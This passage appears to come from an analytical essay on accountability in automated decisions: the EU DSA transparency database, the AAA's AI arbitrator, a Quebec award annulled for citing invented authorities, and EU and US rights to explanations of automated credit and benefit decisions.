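| Rule | Illegality or breach of terms, a category, the ground relied on, and an explanation of up to 2,000 characters | How the platform applied the same rule to similar posts |
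| Facts | A description of up to 5,000 characters | The evidence behind the description |
| Process | What prompted the decision, whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated | The model, its version, its instructions |

The only identifier for the content is an optional barcode, which can identify a product such as a dangerous toy but not a post. A platform may link to its terms but does not have to. The free-text explanations may be the most informative part of a row, but the European Commission leaves the longer ones out of its downloadable "light" files, so researchers need the fuller version to read them.

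### What researchers found in the database

Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. TikTok filed more than half of them. About 99% of the decisions applied across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area, and only TikTok, YouTube and X reported decisions specific to certain countries. The 99% figure describes where restrictions took effect, not whether platforms applied their rules consistently. A platform could remove one of two identical posts, leave the other up, and still record the removal as applying across the EU.

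They also found that manual decisions were slower than automated ones, often much slower. TikTok's median delay for decisions specific to France was over 30 days. People may work more slowly than software, or they may get the harder cases. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they could not see the posts. None of the eight platforms reported the language of the content, so nobody could use the database to check whether moderation is worse in, say, Maltese than in English.

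*Automated Transparency* (2024), a study of 131 million statements from 15 platforms, found that platforms mostly restricted content for breaching their own terms rather than for breaking the law (cited in Papaevangelou and Votta). An outsider who wants to understand a row therefore usually has to interpret a company's policy, with all the difficulties described above.

Platforms often don't identify the breach precisely. For *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) collected 1.58 billion statements by the same eight platforms from March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections. They wanted to know whether moderation changed around the vote and whether the data had improved since the database opened. They saw no general change around the elections. The clearest exception was a spike at LinkedIn in September, which they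 could connect to election misinformation because LinkedIn had used the specific category for it. TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on one day in May, but its statements were too generic for the researchers to tell whether this was related to the election. They could not rule out that platforms had responded to the elections in ways the database did not show.

The data had hardly improved. Platforms had to choose a category for each violation, and one option, "scope of platform service", covered everything from nudity to age restrictions. Its average share across the platforms was 42.7% in the first 100 days of the database and 41.0% in the last 100 days of the study. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields. There were also errors, including about 12,000 statements, all filed by TikTok on one day, that listed posts as moderated before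 they were published. In July 2025 the Commission renamed the category "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and it is now the most common one in the database.

From the same month, the Commission also required platforms to use a common format for their transparency reports, which give totals for a whole period. This made it much easier to compare the totals with the individual statements. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for the second half of 2025, using the reports of the eight platforms and all 630 million statements they had filed.

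The two sources should describe the same decisions, but often they did not. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it had taken against users' content on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, while the database held only 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million such actions but filed statements for only 690,000. For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, each platform's two totals were within about 10% of each other. Sometimes the database held more actions than the platform reported. Snapchat's statements included 1.76 million actions prompted by outside reports of illegal content, while its transparency report gave fewer than 3,000.

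Platforms also contradicted themselves about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked almost all its decisions as manual, although it apparently made them on the day the content appeared. The database is therefore seriously misleading about how often these companies' decisions are fully automated.

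Trujillo and colleagues scored each platform's data from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on criteria such as completeness and consistency. X received 1.0 for its statements and 4.67 for its report, and the researchers suspect that separate teams prepare them. The scores involve some judgment, particularly in weighting the criteria, but X's two scores are too far apart for that to explain the difference. Platforms must file without undue delay, but the median delay was 31 days for X and about 18 days for TikTok. X also filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period.

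The reports also include figures on how well automated moderation works, which are the closest they come to measuring whether decisions are right, but these figures can reveal little. For users' content, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy (the share of all posts that its system classified correctly) but only 0.15% recall (the share of violating posts that it caught). Both figures can be true if violations are rare, although a recall this low may also be a reporting mistake. For someone whose video YouTube removed, the relevant figure is precision, the share of flagged posts that broke a rule, which was 86%. All of these figures depend on YouTube's own judgments of what counts as a violation, which outsiders cannot check.

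### Whether an outsider can tell that a decision was right

The records can be used to check whether platforms follow procedure. Researchers used them to show that X's account of its own moderation was implausible. According to Shahi and colleagues, X's poor transparency was one reason the Commission opened formal proceedings against it in December 2023. In Lazar's terms, the public could see, without seeing any posts, that a powerful institution was not meeting a duty that binds it.

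An outsider cannot rely on the published rows to judge whether a particular decision was right. Suppose a platform removes two photographs for nudity, one pornographic and the other of a mother breastfeeding, which its terms allow. If its software mistook the second for pornography, the two rows could still be identical, each recording an image, a removal, the clause on nudity and a fully automated decision. An outsider could not find the mistake from these rows. She also could not tell whether the platform treats like cases alike, because she cannot see which cases are alike, and posts that the platform left up have no row.

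The mother is better placed in one respect, since she has the photograph and the statement of reasons for her case. But she does not know how the platform treated similar photographs. The platforms' reports give totals for complaints and reversals, and the largest platforms must undergo independent audits, but she cannot tell from a total whether her case was one of the mistakes.

Outsiders can check Bluesky's moderation decisions against the content, because its posts and most of the labels that its moderation service applies are public. Majumdar and colleagues examined 1,000 labelled posts, spread evenly over nine labels, and judged that 83.7% of them broke the rules. They also examined 1,000 unlabelled posts chosen for their similarity to the labelled ones, and thought that 34.6% should have had a label. The researchers made these judgements themselves, without the rules that Bluesky's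 human moderators use, so some of the apparent errors may be differences of interpretation. Even so, they could learn more about whether Bluesky's decisions were right from 2,000 posts than anyone could learn about Facebook's from hundreds of millions of rows of data.

The legal scholar Paddy Leerssen has suggested adding a link to the moderated content in each row. This would not work for content that the platform has deleted, and keeping deleted posts public would expose their authors and sometimes their victims. Article 40 of the DSA instead lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. They could draw a random sample of decisions, read the posts in confidence and publish an error rate. Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers have so far met substantial obstacles in getting this access.

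A smaller change would help individual users. Every row already has a reference number that is unique within the platform. If platforms included this number in the notice they send a user, she could find the public record of her case, compare it with what the platform told her, and publish it with the post if she wanted others to judge.

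## Who decides when an AI system drafts the decision

Platforms that file statements under the DSA must mark each decision as fully, partly or not automated. "Partly" could cover both a moderator who thinks hard about a post that software found and one who approves whatever the software proposes. The difference matters when a law or contract entitles people to a particular person's judgment. Two recent examples come from arbitration, in which the sides to a dispute appoint a private judge and agree to accept the ruling.

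### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties, such as a builder and a subcontractor arguing over an unpaid invoice, and only those that an arbitrator can settle from documents without hearing witnesses. The procedure, which the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out, runs as follows:

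1. Both parties opt in. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Each party submits its claims and evidence.
3. The system summarises what each party has argued, and the parties check the summary and report mistakes.
4. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
5. A human arbitrator, whom the AAA has trained for this work, reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and signs and issues the award.

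The third step improves on ordinary arbitration, where a party may not learn that the arbitrator misunderstood her argument until she reads the award. The parties can correct the system's summary of their arguments, and the human arbitrator also sees their comments. But the parties never see the draft award, so they cannot respond to the system's view of who should win or find out afterwards what the human changed.

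The system was trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Sinnott, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG. AAA-ICDR then refined it with expert-labelled examples. The draft will therefore tend to reflect the decisions of earlier arbitrators, whom the parties did not choose. Since arbitration is usually confidential, the parties also cannot easily check whether the past awards favour, say, contractors over owners.

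There is little evidence about results. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The AAA's claims that the system is 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper must therefore have come from testing. The AAA also told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026) that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%.

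The American Arbitration Association (AAA) planned to add other kinds of dispute to its platform later in 2026, but its July *Release Notes* still limited the platform to claims for money and excluded binding awards in California. Parties can also choose a non-binding award. A companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, predicts an outcome from one side's documents alone, and the AAA hopes that trying it will make people less wary of the platform.

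### An award with invented authorities

Parties who use the AAA's system know that software will write the first draft. In a Quebec arbitration, the parties expected a human arbitrator to decide their case, but he apparently gave much of the work to an AI tool without telling them. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned Osman, a company that runs a residence for adults who need care. Osman wanted about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority for a period when, it argued, it had beds available but was not paid.

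The authority refused in 2021. Its agreement with Osman allowed 90 days to file a formal notice of disagreement, but Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, did not file one until August 2024. The arbitrator heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

The award cited an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award to show that parties may set such deadlines by contract. Nobody could find the article, and the other four sources did not exist. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases.

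Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award. They argued first that the 90-day limit was unlawful. The court rejected this argument because it had no power to correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, and because Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar 120-day limit in a real decision. They also argued that the arbitrator had not followed the arbitration procedure, because he had delegated part of his decision to an AI tool. On 22 April 2026, the court accepted this second argument, annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

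The court therefore annulled the award even though its conclusion may well have been correct. Similarly, the imaginary company judges Nevada's benefit claims accurately but has no right to judge them. The court added that the breach had probably affected the outcome, since an arbitrator who checked his authorities might have reconsidered. That is possible, because another arbitrator had decided the same issue the other way, but the question of who decided is a stronger ground for annulment.

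### The line between assistance and delegation

The court gave several reasons why an arbitrator must decide in person. The parties choose him, so they can expect him to make the decision. He must keep his deliberations secret so that the award reflects only his opinion. Writing reasons is part of judging, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Finally, the court cited the maxim "he who decides must hear". A hearing is of little use to a party unless the person who listens to her also decides. Both sides in Osman's case argued before the arbitrator for half a day, which would have been pointless if a chatbot that had not heard them decided the case.

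An arbitrator may still use research assistants, clerks, translators and the lawyers' own notes, and may consult colleagues, as long as he remains responsible for the drafting. The health authority cited court rulings about Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays visa applicants' information to Canadian immigration officers. The Quebec court replied that judges had upheld the visa decisions in those cases because the evidence showed that officers, not the software, had made them. It also said that an award need not be annulled merely because the arbitrator used AI as a drafting tool or cited something wrongly. A court should consider how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award.

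(The court's general remarks about AI are partly out of date. It describes computer programs as following fixed logic towards a predetermined result, which is true of a tax calculator but not of a language model. The rule against delegation does not depend on these remarks, and would apply to a perfectly reliable system.)

The court had no expert evidence that the arbitrator had used AI. It inferred this, on the balance of probabilities, because every authority supporting his legal reasoning was fictitious. It concluded that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. He certainly failed to check, but it is less certain that he delegated. An arbitrator who made up his mind at the hearing and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases could have ended up with the same five citations. He would have been very careless, but the conclusion would have been his own. The court would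 presumably answer that an arbitrator has not finished deciding until he has worked out his reasons.

Lawyers disagree about what was wrong with the award. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) faults the arbitrator for using generative AI in drafting it. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, similarly writes that the court set the award aside because the arbitrator used AI to help write the reasons. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* attributes the problem to the damage that invented authorities did to the integrity of the process, not to the use of AI. Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, and the firm Gowling WLG say the ruling rests on the parties' right to be heard. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* identifies a serious breach of the procedure the parties had agreed on.

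The judgment fits this last reading best. The court accepted that AI use is not a statutory ground for annulment, and Osman and ARIHQ had withdrawn their separate argument about the right to be heard. The maxim about hearing helps explain why parties can expect their arbitrator to decide the case himself, but the ground for annulment was that he had departed from the agreed procedure by not doing so.

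The disagreement will matter when an arbitrator signs an AI-written award that cites only real cases. If the fault in Osman's case was AI drafting, the new award should be set aside too. If the fault was inventing authorities, the new award should stand. If the fault was delegation, the outcome depends on what the arbitrator did before signing, which someone would have to prove.

### When the draft contains no visible error

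Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases. Osman could prove its case only because the tool was bad at legal research. A better tool would have cited the real decision about the 120-day limit. The arbitrator would have done no more judging, but Osman would probably never have suspected anything.

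Even then, Osman would have lost the test that comes from the decision-maker having to write out the reasons, since someone who reads a fluent draft may never notice that the opposite conclusion was also arguable. Many disputes also depend on judgment, such as how much of a building delay to blame on each side. These questions may have no single correct answer, and the parties agreed to accept a particular person's view of them.

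The order of work seems a better guide to who decides than the amount of text the software writes. Suppose an arbitrator reads the file, decides who should win and why, and then has software turn her notes into prose. The judgment is hers even if she typed very little of the award. If the software proposes the outcome first and she looks for reasons to disagree, she acts more like an appeal court. The American Arbitration Association's system works in this second way. The association insists that every award remains the human arbitrator's. This is fair as a statement about responsibility, because she signs the award and must answer for it, but her signature does not show that she judged the case.

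In these disputes, "he who decides must hear" fairly clearly requires the human arbitrator to read what the parties submitted. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* confirms that she holds no hearing, so reading their submissions is her only way to hear them. If she reads just the summary and the draft, she knows their arguments only at second hand. The July release notes list a known fault in which a page may wrongly indicate that the claimant filed no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on that page might miss the mistake, but she would spot it immediately if she opened the file.

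The most convincing evidence that she had judged the case would be a short note of her provisional view, with the time recorded, from before she opened the draft. A log of the documents she read would help too. So would final reasons that deal with an objection the parties had raised and the draft had missed. Edits to the draft prove less than one might expect, because an arbitrator can polish the sentences without thinking about the result, and one who has thought hard about it may find nothing to change. (She may also judge the case herself and still miss errors, but that is a different failing.)

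The AAA's software already includes a step that could supply some of this evidence. Arbitrators must give feedback on the key issues before they move on to the amounts. A fault let them move on without finishing the feedback until the July release fixed it. The AAA does not report that any arbitrator did so in a real case, but the fault shows that a signed award does not prove the review took place.

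Parties may find it hard to obtain evidence of this kind. The Quebec court forbade delegation partly because deliberations are secret, but that secrecy also makes delegation hard to discover. In the United States, federal law lets courts annul awards only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding her powers. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government he doubts that an invented citation would be enough on its own to annul an award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the plaintiff accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute, but a federal court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

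As a compromise, the arbitral institution could keep the log and the provisional note and release them only to a court considering a challenge. The court could then check whether the arbitrator had formed her own view, without either party reading her private thoughts about the case.

### Consent, law and terms of service

How much a decision-maker may delegate depends on where her authority comes from. In Osman's case, the arbitrator's authority came from an agreement between the parties, so the court asked whether the arbitrator had followed the agreed procedure. By the same reasoning, two construction firms that opt in to the AAA's system have little cause to complain when software drafts their award, but they would have a complaint if the human review the AAA promised did not take place. They might want to agree to a decision by software alone, but Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio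 State University, told Bloomberg Government that it is questionable whether such an award would be enforceable under federal law.

California's governor signed a law on 30 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), that forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The law makes no exception for parties who agree to it. Arbitrators must also tell the parties before they rely on AI-generated information from outside the record.

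The AAA opposed the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) read an earlier version as ruling out the AAA's tool in California-based arbitration. Analysing the evidence and applying the law look like parts of the decision-making process, though the AAA could argue that an arbitrator who reviews a draft has delegated nothing. Horton thinks a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

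A ban is easier to defend when it protects people whose consent means little. The AAA expects to eventually extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. Because parties can agree to AI arbitration before any dispute arises, a company could presumably put it in a standard contract, and an employee would "opt in" by accepting the job. It would make more sense to let businesses choose AI drafting once they have a dispute, and to refuse to enforce a clause against a consumer who never read it.

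When a law appoints the decision-maker, the parties cannot authorise that person to delegate the decision, because the law gave the power. Canadian law follows an old maxim that someone who holds a delegated power may not pass it on unless the statute permits it. If Nevada's law followed the same maxim, a claimant could not release the referee from deciding her appeal, even if she were happy for software to decide it. The legislature could, with or without her consent. The Canadian Judicial Council similarly tells judges that they may not delegate decisions to a computer program, however capable it is, as the Quebec Superior Court has noted.

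Meta's power over accounts depends largely on its terms of service, which users accept without negotiating and usually without reading. Users do not choose who will apply the terms. If software closes someone's account, she cannot object that a particular person should have judged her case, unless the terms or the law gave her a right to that person's judgment. The rule against delegation therefore protects people least when their consent was weakest. If she objects to automation, she may have to argue that Meta should not have this power over her at all.

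### Can good procedure replace public authorship?

Abiri argues that a private company cannot answer this deeper objection by improving its procedures: "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". Platforms have written their rules in legal language, professionalised their decision-makers and created appeals. Meta has also set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that has a charter and issues reasoned opinions. Abiri accepts that such measures can make moderation less arbitrary, but holds that they only improve how Meta uses its power, without giving a reason why Meta should have it.

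Public authorship here means that the rules come from an institution people accept as their own, such as a legislature, an agency or a regulator that supervises an industry code. Abiri proposes, among other things, a public constitution for AI models, which a political community would adopt openly, with published reasons, and could later amend. Panels of representative citizens might help write it, but the adopting institution would have to respond to their proposals, or people would see the panels' involvement as mere ceremony.

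Arbitration is probably the best counterexample. If two construction firms freely choose an arbitrator to settle their dispute, her power over them seems perfectly legitimate, even though no legislature assigned her the case. The Quebec court calls arbitration an expression of citizens' contractual freedom. On this view, Meta's problem is that its users' consent is poor, and it could fix this by giving them real alternatives and a say in who decides, without any public body writing its rules.

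This is a good reply to the general claim that private authority needs public authorship, but it helps Meta less than it may seem to. An arbitral award mostly affects the parties who agreed to the arbitration. When Meta removes a post, the removal also affects everyone who would have read it, and they may never have agreed to anything. Arbitration also depends on public law. Quebec's legislature permits it, excludes family matters, and lets courts annul awards that break the rules.

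Abiri could therefore say that arbitration indirectly has a public author. But this would make public authorship much easier to achieve, because the EU has also legislated on how platforms must treat their users. The dispute would then be about how much of the rulebook a public body has to write. Under the DSA, platforms still write most of the rules on what people may post.

Abiri's claim is about what people will accept as rightful, so evidence about their attitudes is relevant too. In Fu, Xu and Zhang's survey research in China, signs of fair procedure, such as respectful treatment and a chance to speak, raised perceived legitimacy more than legal form did. This suggests that fair procedure can win acceptance without public authorship. Abiri answers that acceptance based on legal form alone is fragile, especially in democracies, where people expect to have a say. That seems plausible,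 but we cannot learn much about it from research in China.

Osman's case also shows that contract and public authorship can be combined. ARIHQ negotiated the 90-day limit and the list of ten possible arbitrators with the health minister, under a law that binds the association's members to what it signs. Facebook's users have no comparable body to negotiate with Meta over its rules and who hears appeals. Creating one would be hard, because care providers all want the government to pay them properly, whereas Facebook's users disagree about what other people should be allowed to post.

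## What reasons a person is owed

The arbitrator in Osman's case at least gave reasons, though an AI tool probably supplied them. When an automated system decides against people, they often learn only that they did not meet the criteria. How much more the institution owes them depends on the purpose of giving reasons.

### Commitment and self-advocacy

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a referee in Nevada awards unemployment benefits to a woman who resigned, explaining that her employer had cut her pay by a third. The referee implies that a pay cut of that size is reason enough to resign. If another claimant resigns over a similar cut, the referee has to award him benefits too, or explain what makes his case different. Schauer allows that stronger considerations can override this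 commitment.

Some decision-makers give no reasons, and so avoid committing themselves on later cases. Juries return verdicts without explaining them, and the US Supreme Court rarely says why it refuses to hear a case. Schauer thinks this can be sensible, because someone who decides one case may not foresee what her reason would imply for others. This justification is weaker for a bank that uses a scoring model, since the model already determines how the bank will treat every possible applicant.

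Even so, a bank can give true reasons that commit it to very little. A bank whose model weighs hundreds of features may refuse one applicant because her salary is low and lend to another who earns less but has lived longer at their current address. "Your salary was too low" is true of the first applicant because a higher salary would have got her the loan, but the bank does not refuse everyone with that salary. To commit itself to a rule in Schauer's way, the bank would have to say more, for example that the salary was too low for someone with her debts and so short a time at her address.

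Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), is more concerned with the person who receives the reasons. She argues that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", roughly the ability to represent their interests to those who decide about them and to pursue those interests within an institution's rules. Part of this is planning, as when a rejected job applicant in Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, and can go and look for one. The other part, which Huang and Grote take to be central to Vredenburgh's argument, is speaking up about an institution's past decisions.

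Planning also depends on the commitment Schauer describes. If a bank tells an applicant that she needs to earn €500 more and then retrains its model before she reapplies, it may have wasted her effort.

Some philosophers doubt that self-advocacy alone establishes a right to an explanation. A novelist would find a publisher's reasons for rejecting her book very useful, but the publisher probably doesn't owe her any. Power seems to be the missing condition, because an agency that can stop someone's benefits has far more control over her life than one publisher among many has over an author's. This could explain why the agency owes her an explanation.

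### When EU law requires an explanation

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, that a law authorises, or to which she has explicitly consented. If the controller (whoever decides why and how to process her data) relies on contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

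Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article expressly requires anyone to explain a particular decision to her. Only the preamble mentions such an explanation, and it is not binding, so for years scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

The word "solely" also seemed to give companies a loophole. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in 2023. As the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying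 out or ending a contract with the person.

Without this ruling, a refused borrower could have been left without an explanation from either company, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which knew how it had calculated it, said that it had made no decision. In SCHUFA's case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan.

The same reasoning might apply to a system that drafts decisions for an official. If she nearly always signs the draft, then perhaps the draft is the decision. This would extend the ruling, which concerned a probability score, but it would stop an institution from avoiding Article 22 merely by adding a signature. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links a breach of the article to an €825 million fine against Uber.

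### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what the explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

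CK complained to the data protection authority. An Austrian court later ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of its automated assessment, or at least by failing to explain properly why it could not. The court that had to enforce this ruling did not know what the company had to disclose, so it asked the CJEU.

In *Automated credit assessment* (27 February 2025), the CJEU held that the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used, and how. The court relied partly on the wording of Article 15 and the GDPR's general requirement that information be clear and accessible. It also relied on the purpose of the information, which is to let people use their rights under Article 22 to express their view and contest the decision. They cannot do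 this effectively without knowing why the decision went against them.

The court therefore derived the right to an explanation from the right to contest, as some legal scholars had already proposed. Its reasoning is close to the backward-looking half of Vredenburgh's argument. It also implies that an explanation is good enough if the person could use it to challenge the decision, which is a fairly definite test.

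The word "actually" matters because it means the court requires what the technical literature would call a faithful explanation. Neither a general account of how credit scoring works nor a plausible reason that had played no part in the result would tell CK what Dun & Bradstreet had done with her data. Her case shows why faithfulness matters, since any explanation she received would have to account for a refusal that followed a good score.

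A company cannot satisfy the court by disclosing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggests that it could be appropriate instead to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Arthur Cox adds that the company may also have to show her the data it created itself, such as her credit profile.

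This kind of statement is a counterfactual. Software can generate one by searching for the smallest change to the person's data that would reverse the decision. In the earlier notation, it looks for the list of features *x′* closest to her real list *x* for which *p̂*(*x′*) > *τ*. Somebody has to decide what "closest" means, for instance whether earning €500 more a month is a bigger change than owing €3,000 less. The search only needs the model's outputs, so it works even when nobody understands how the model works internally.

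### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its scoring logic was a trade secret. The CJEU accepted that the right to protection of personal data is not absolute and that a company's secrets deserve some protection, but it left the decision on disclosure to the data protection authority or a court. A controller that considers the information secret must give it to one of these bodies, which weighs the interests on each side and determines how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake, and the weighing should not leave the person with no information.

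*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* points out that consumers still have no direct right to the secret part, such as how heavily the agency weighs each piece of data. An authority may examine it and keep it from them. Lazar similarly suggests that elected representatives could examine secret systems on the public's behalf. This kind of review works less well here, because CK needs the explanation to answer it. The authority can check whether the calculation followed the company's own rules, but CK is more likely to notice that it used an old address or someone else's unpaid bill.

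In practice, companies may rarely need to reveal much. Arthur Cox advises them to have a simple explanation ready so that the question of disclosing technical details doesn't arise. A good explanation of one decision reveals little about the model, although a competitor that collected thousands of these explanations could probably work out a fair amount about it.

### Three letters about one refusal

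The court's standard is easier to assess with an example. Take the bank from earlier, which lends only if the estimated probability of repayment is above 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose its model uses just two facts, an applicant's monthly salary *s* and her existing credit *d*, both in thousands of euros:

*p̂* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 1 + 0.6*s* − 0.1*d*

According to the bank's records, the applicant earns €2,100 and owes €3,600. This gives *z* = 1.9 and *p̂* = 0.87, so the bank refuses her. She actually earns €3,100, but someone mistyped the figure. With the correct salary, *z* would have been 2.5 and *p̂* 0.92, and she would have got the loan.

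The first letter is boilerplate:

> Unfortunately, your application did not meet our lending criteria. Our automated system considers a range of information, including income and existing credit. We test it regularly for accuracy and fairness.

The second gives the formula:

> We refused your application because *p̂* was not above 0.9, where *p̂* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) and *z* = 1 + 0.6*s* − 0.1*d*. *s* is your monthly salary and *d* is your existing credit, both in thousands of euros.

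The third gives specific reasons:

> We refused your application because your salary is too low for the amount you already owe. We used a monthly salary of €2,100 and existing credit of €3,600. Our system estimated an 87% chance that you would repay, and we lend only above 90%. We would have approved the loan if your salary had been €2,600, or if your existing credit had been €600. If either figure is wrong, or you disagree with our decision, you can reply and a member of staff will reconsider it.

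| What the court asks for | Boilerplate | Formula | Specific reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of her data the bank used | Two examples, without figures | Both kinds, without figures | Both kinds, with figures |
| How the bank used them | No | Fully, for someone who can read it | In outline |
| Concise and intelligible | Concise but uninformative | Not to most people | Yes |
| Enough to challenge the decision | No | Only if she does the calculation | Yes |

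The boilerplate clearly fails. Its sentence about testing might help justify using the system at all, but a model can be accurate for thousands of applicants and still have the wrong salary for this one.

The formula could help an applicant who is good at maths. She could enter her true salary, get 0.92, and realise that the bank must have used a different figure. But most people could not do this, and the bank's real model would have far more than two inputs. The court is right to require an explanation that doesn't depend on the applicant's mathematical ability.

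The third letter meets the standard, mainly because it includes the figures the bank used. It could have stated only that the bank would have approved the loan if her salary had been €500 higher. That counterfactual is accurate and phrased in the usual way, but it would have hidden the mistake, because she would probably have assumed that the bank wanted her to earn €3,600. Companies that follow the court's suggestion should therefore state the recorded value as well as the change. Even then, the letter would help her less if the fault lay in the model rather than in her data.

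### What American lenders have to say

Since the 1970s, the United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

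Both the boilerplate and the formula would therefore also fail in the United States. But a valid notice could be much shorter than the third letter. It might say only "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", because the official commentary on the regulation does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. That would tell someone who really did earn €2,100 what the problem was, but our applicant would be surprised and would have to ask more questions before she discovered the typing error.

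On paper, the EU standard is more useful for finding mistakes in a person's data. American law applies whether a person or a machine refused the credit, so nobody has to argue about whether the decision was "solely" automated. The applicant also learns with the refusal that she can have reasons, whereas someone in CK's position has to know that Article 15 exists and make a request. But Regulation B does not give her a right to have anyone reconsider the decision, even if she learns exactly why the lender refused her.

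### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A person can demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must affect her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, but not to those used for critical infrastructure.

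The article also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so an official who thinks carefully about a system's recommendation would still owe an explanation. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This is especially useful in the cases from the last section, because a person who learns what part the software played can ask whether the official really decided. But the article does not specifically require the deployer to show her the data it used about her, and it applies only where EU law does not already give her the same right.

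It is not entirely clear when people can first rely on Article 86. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the law postponed the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027.

Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, separate from the duties on high-risk systems, so one could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the EU postponed the framework that contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until a court or the legislature settles this, it seems safest to assume that people will be able to use the right from 2 December 2027, though they can already use their rights under the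 GDPR.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR in a separate law, the Digital Omnibus. The November 2025 proposal would have reworded Article 22 to say when companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then have relied on the contract exception without showing that it needed to automate.

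These changes would mostly have affected whether a company may automate a decision, not what it must tell the person afterwards. The applicant could still have contested the refusal and asked for an explanation, but she could no longer have argued that the bank should have had a person make the decision.

EU governments, which negotiate through the Council, have resisted the rewording. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that the first compromise draft dropped the proposed change to Article 22. A second draft, from April 2026, included a milder version. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) says that this version kept a prohibition with limited exceptions and moved the point about necessity into a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law.

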